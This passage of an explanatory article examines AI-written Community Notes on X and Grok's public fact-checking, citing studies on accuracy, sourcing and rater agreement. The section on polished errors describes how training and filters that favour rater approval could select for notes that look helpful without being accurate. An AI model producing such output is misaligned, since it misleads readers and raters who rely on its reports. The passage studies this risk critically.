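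The Screenshot Rejector is designed to catch this error, because a source for the 2017 date would have to contain the same footage. But other AI writers don't have to run such a check. The episode also shows that a draft can do harm without being approved. In Purnell's data, 71.5 percent of AI notes were still waiting for enough ratings or enough agreement, and anyone who can see such a note can copy it. A screenshot has no working link, and viewers may not know that most proposed notes fail.

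### Whether raters would catch a polished error

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), written by a team that included several of the program's own researchers, warns that polished but misleading notes might win approval. Raters judge helpfulness, and a note can seem helpful because it is clear, neutral in tone and has many links. Raters praise these qualities in AI notes, but the qualities don't prove that a note is accurate, just as a high density of factual claims doesn't prove that a persuasive conversation is accurate.

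The way X's system selects notes makes the concern more serious. The quota, CN Grok's training and most of the Community Writer's filters all favor notes that raters are likely to approve, so if approval and accuracy diverge, the system will select for approval. WebGPT's training created a similar incentive.

Raters do reject errors. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI note that cited ABC News for the statement that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, although he was by then serving a second term. Another called him a private citizen. Raters voted against publishing either. Studies of earlier, human-written notes are also encouraging. In one cited by Miller and colleagues, 97 percent of the COVID-19 vaccine notes examined were entirely accurate.

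The errors that raters are known to have caught were easy to recognize without opening a source. An approved note with a subtle misattribution would be much harder to find, so we can't estimate from a list of caught errors how many got through. Low rejection rates don't show that few got through either, because they come from the same raters whose judgment is in question. Purnell assumes that a rating takes about a minute and a half. If that is roughly right, few raters can be reading two linked pages in full.

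Requiring agreement across political lines probably works better against slant than against shared mistakes. People who dislike a note's conclusion have a reason to look for faults in it. If a note misreports the date of a photograph or the result of a study that neither side cares about, nobody has much reason to check. The evidence therefore gives some reason to think that raters stop blatant and partisan errors, but it doesn't show that they detect unfaithful citations.

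### Asking a chatbot to check a post

X users can also tag Grok in a reply and ask whether a post is true. Grok answers in public, typically within a minute, and nobody votes on the answer before it appears. Wack and Warren cite a count of more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and the rival chatbot Perplexity between February and September 2025. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that about 18 percent of messages to Grok were requests to verify something, and that its replies usually reached few people.

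For most posts that people question, Grok's answer is the only correction on the page. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 such posts from January and February 2026. Only 3.3 percent displayed a Community Note, and the typical note appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found no note on 93.1 percent of the false election claims it checked before the US midterm elections that November.

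Readers often can't check Grok's answers, because 59.8 percent referred only to unnamed reports or searches and 9.8 percent gave no evidence. The other 30.4 percent named a source or included a link. An answer that needs evidence but names no source has a citation recall of zero. The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the answers.

The accuracy of the answers is hard to judge, partly because professional fact-checkers also disagree with each other. In the latest figures that Wack and Warren cite, three fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. An earlier version of the same research, *@Grok Is This True?* by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, used 100 posts and found a wider gap, with 54.5 percent agreement for Grok and 64.0 percent among the fact-checkers.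 When Grok and Perplexity rated the same posts, one called the claim true and the other called it false 13.6 percent of the time.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity.

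Tests of other chatbots also find frequent errors. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false news claims more than 28 percent of the time in January, though the test used only ten claims. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions asked 15 models to predict the fact-checking site PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. The models did poorly on their own and better when the researchers supplied selected evidence, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

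Breaking news is especially difficult because the evidence may not exist yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes inconsistent answers in a set of about 130,000 posts. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) also reports a mixed record for Grok in the 2026 war, although some of its replies cited the fact-checker Factnameh.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact questioned chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles on them, to test whether the answers changed once better evidence was available. One chatbot cited fake news articles as evidence in an early answer about London's mayor, Sadiq Khan. After publication, Grok and one version of Google's Gemini used Full Fact's work to explain correctly that some images of Earth were AI-generated. Two other versions of Gemini still answered incorrectly.
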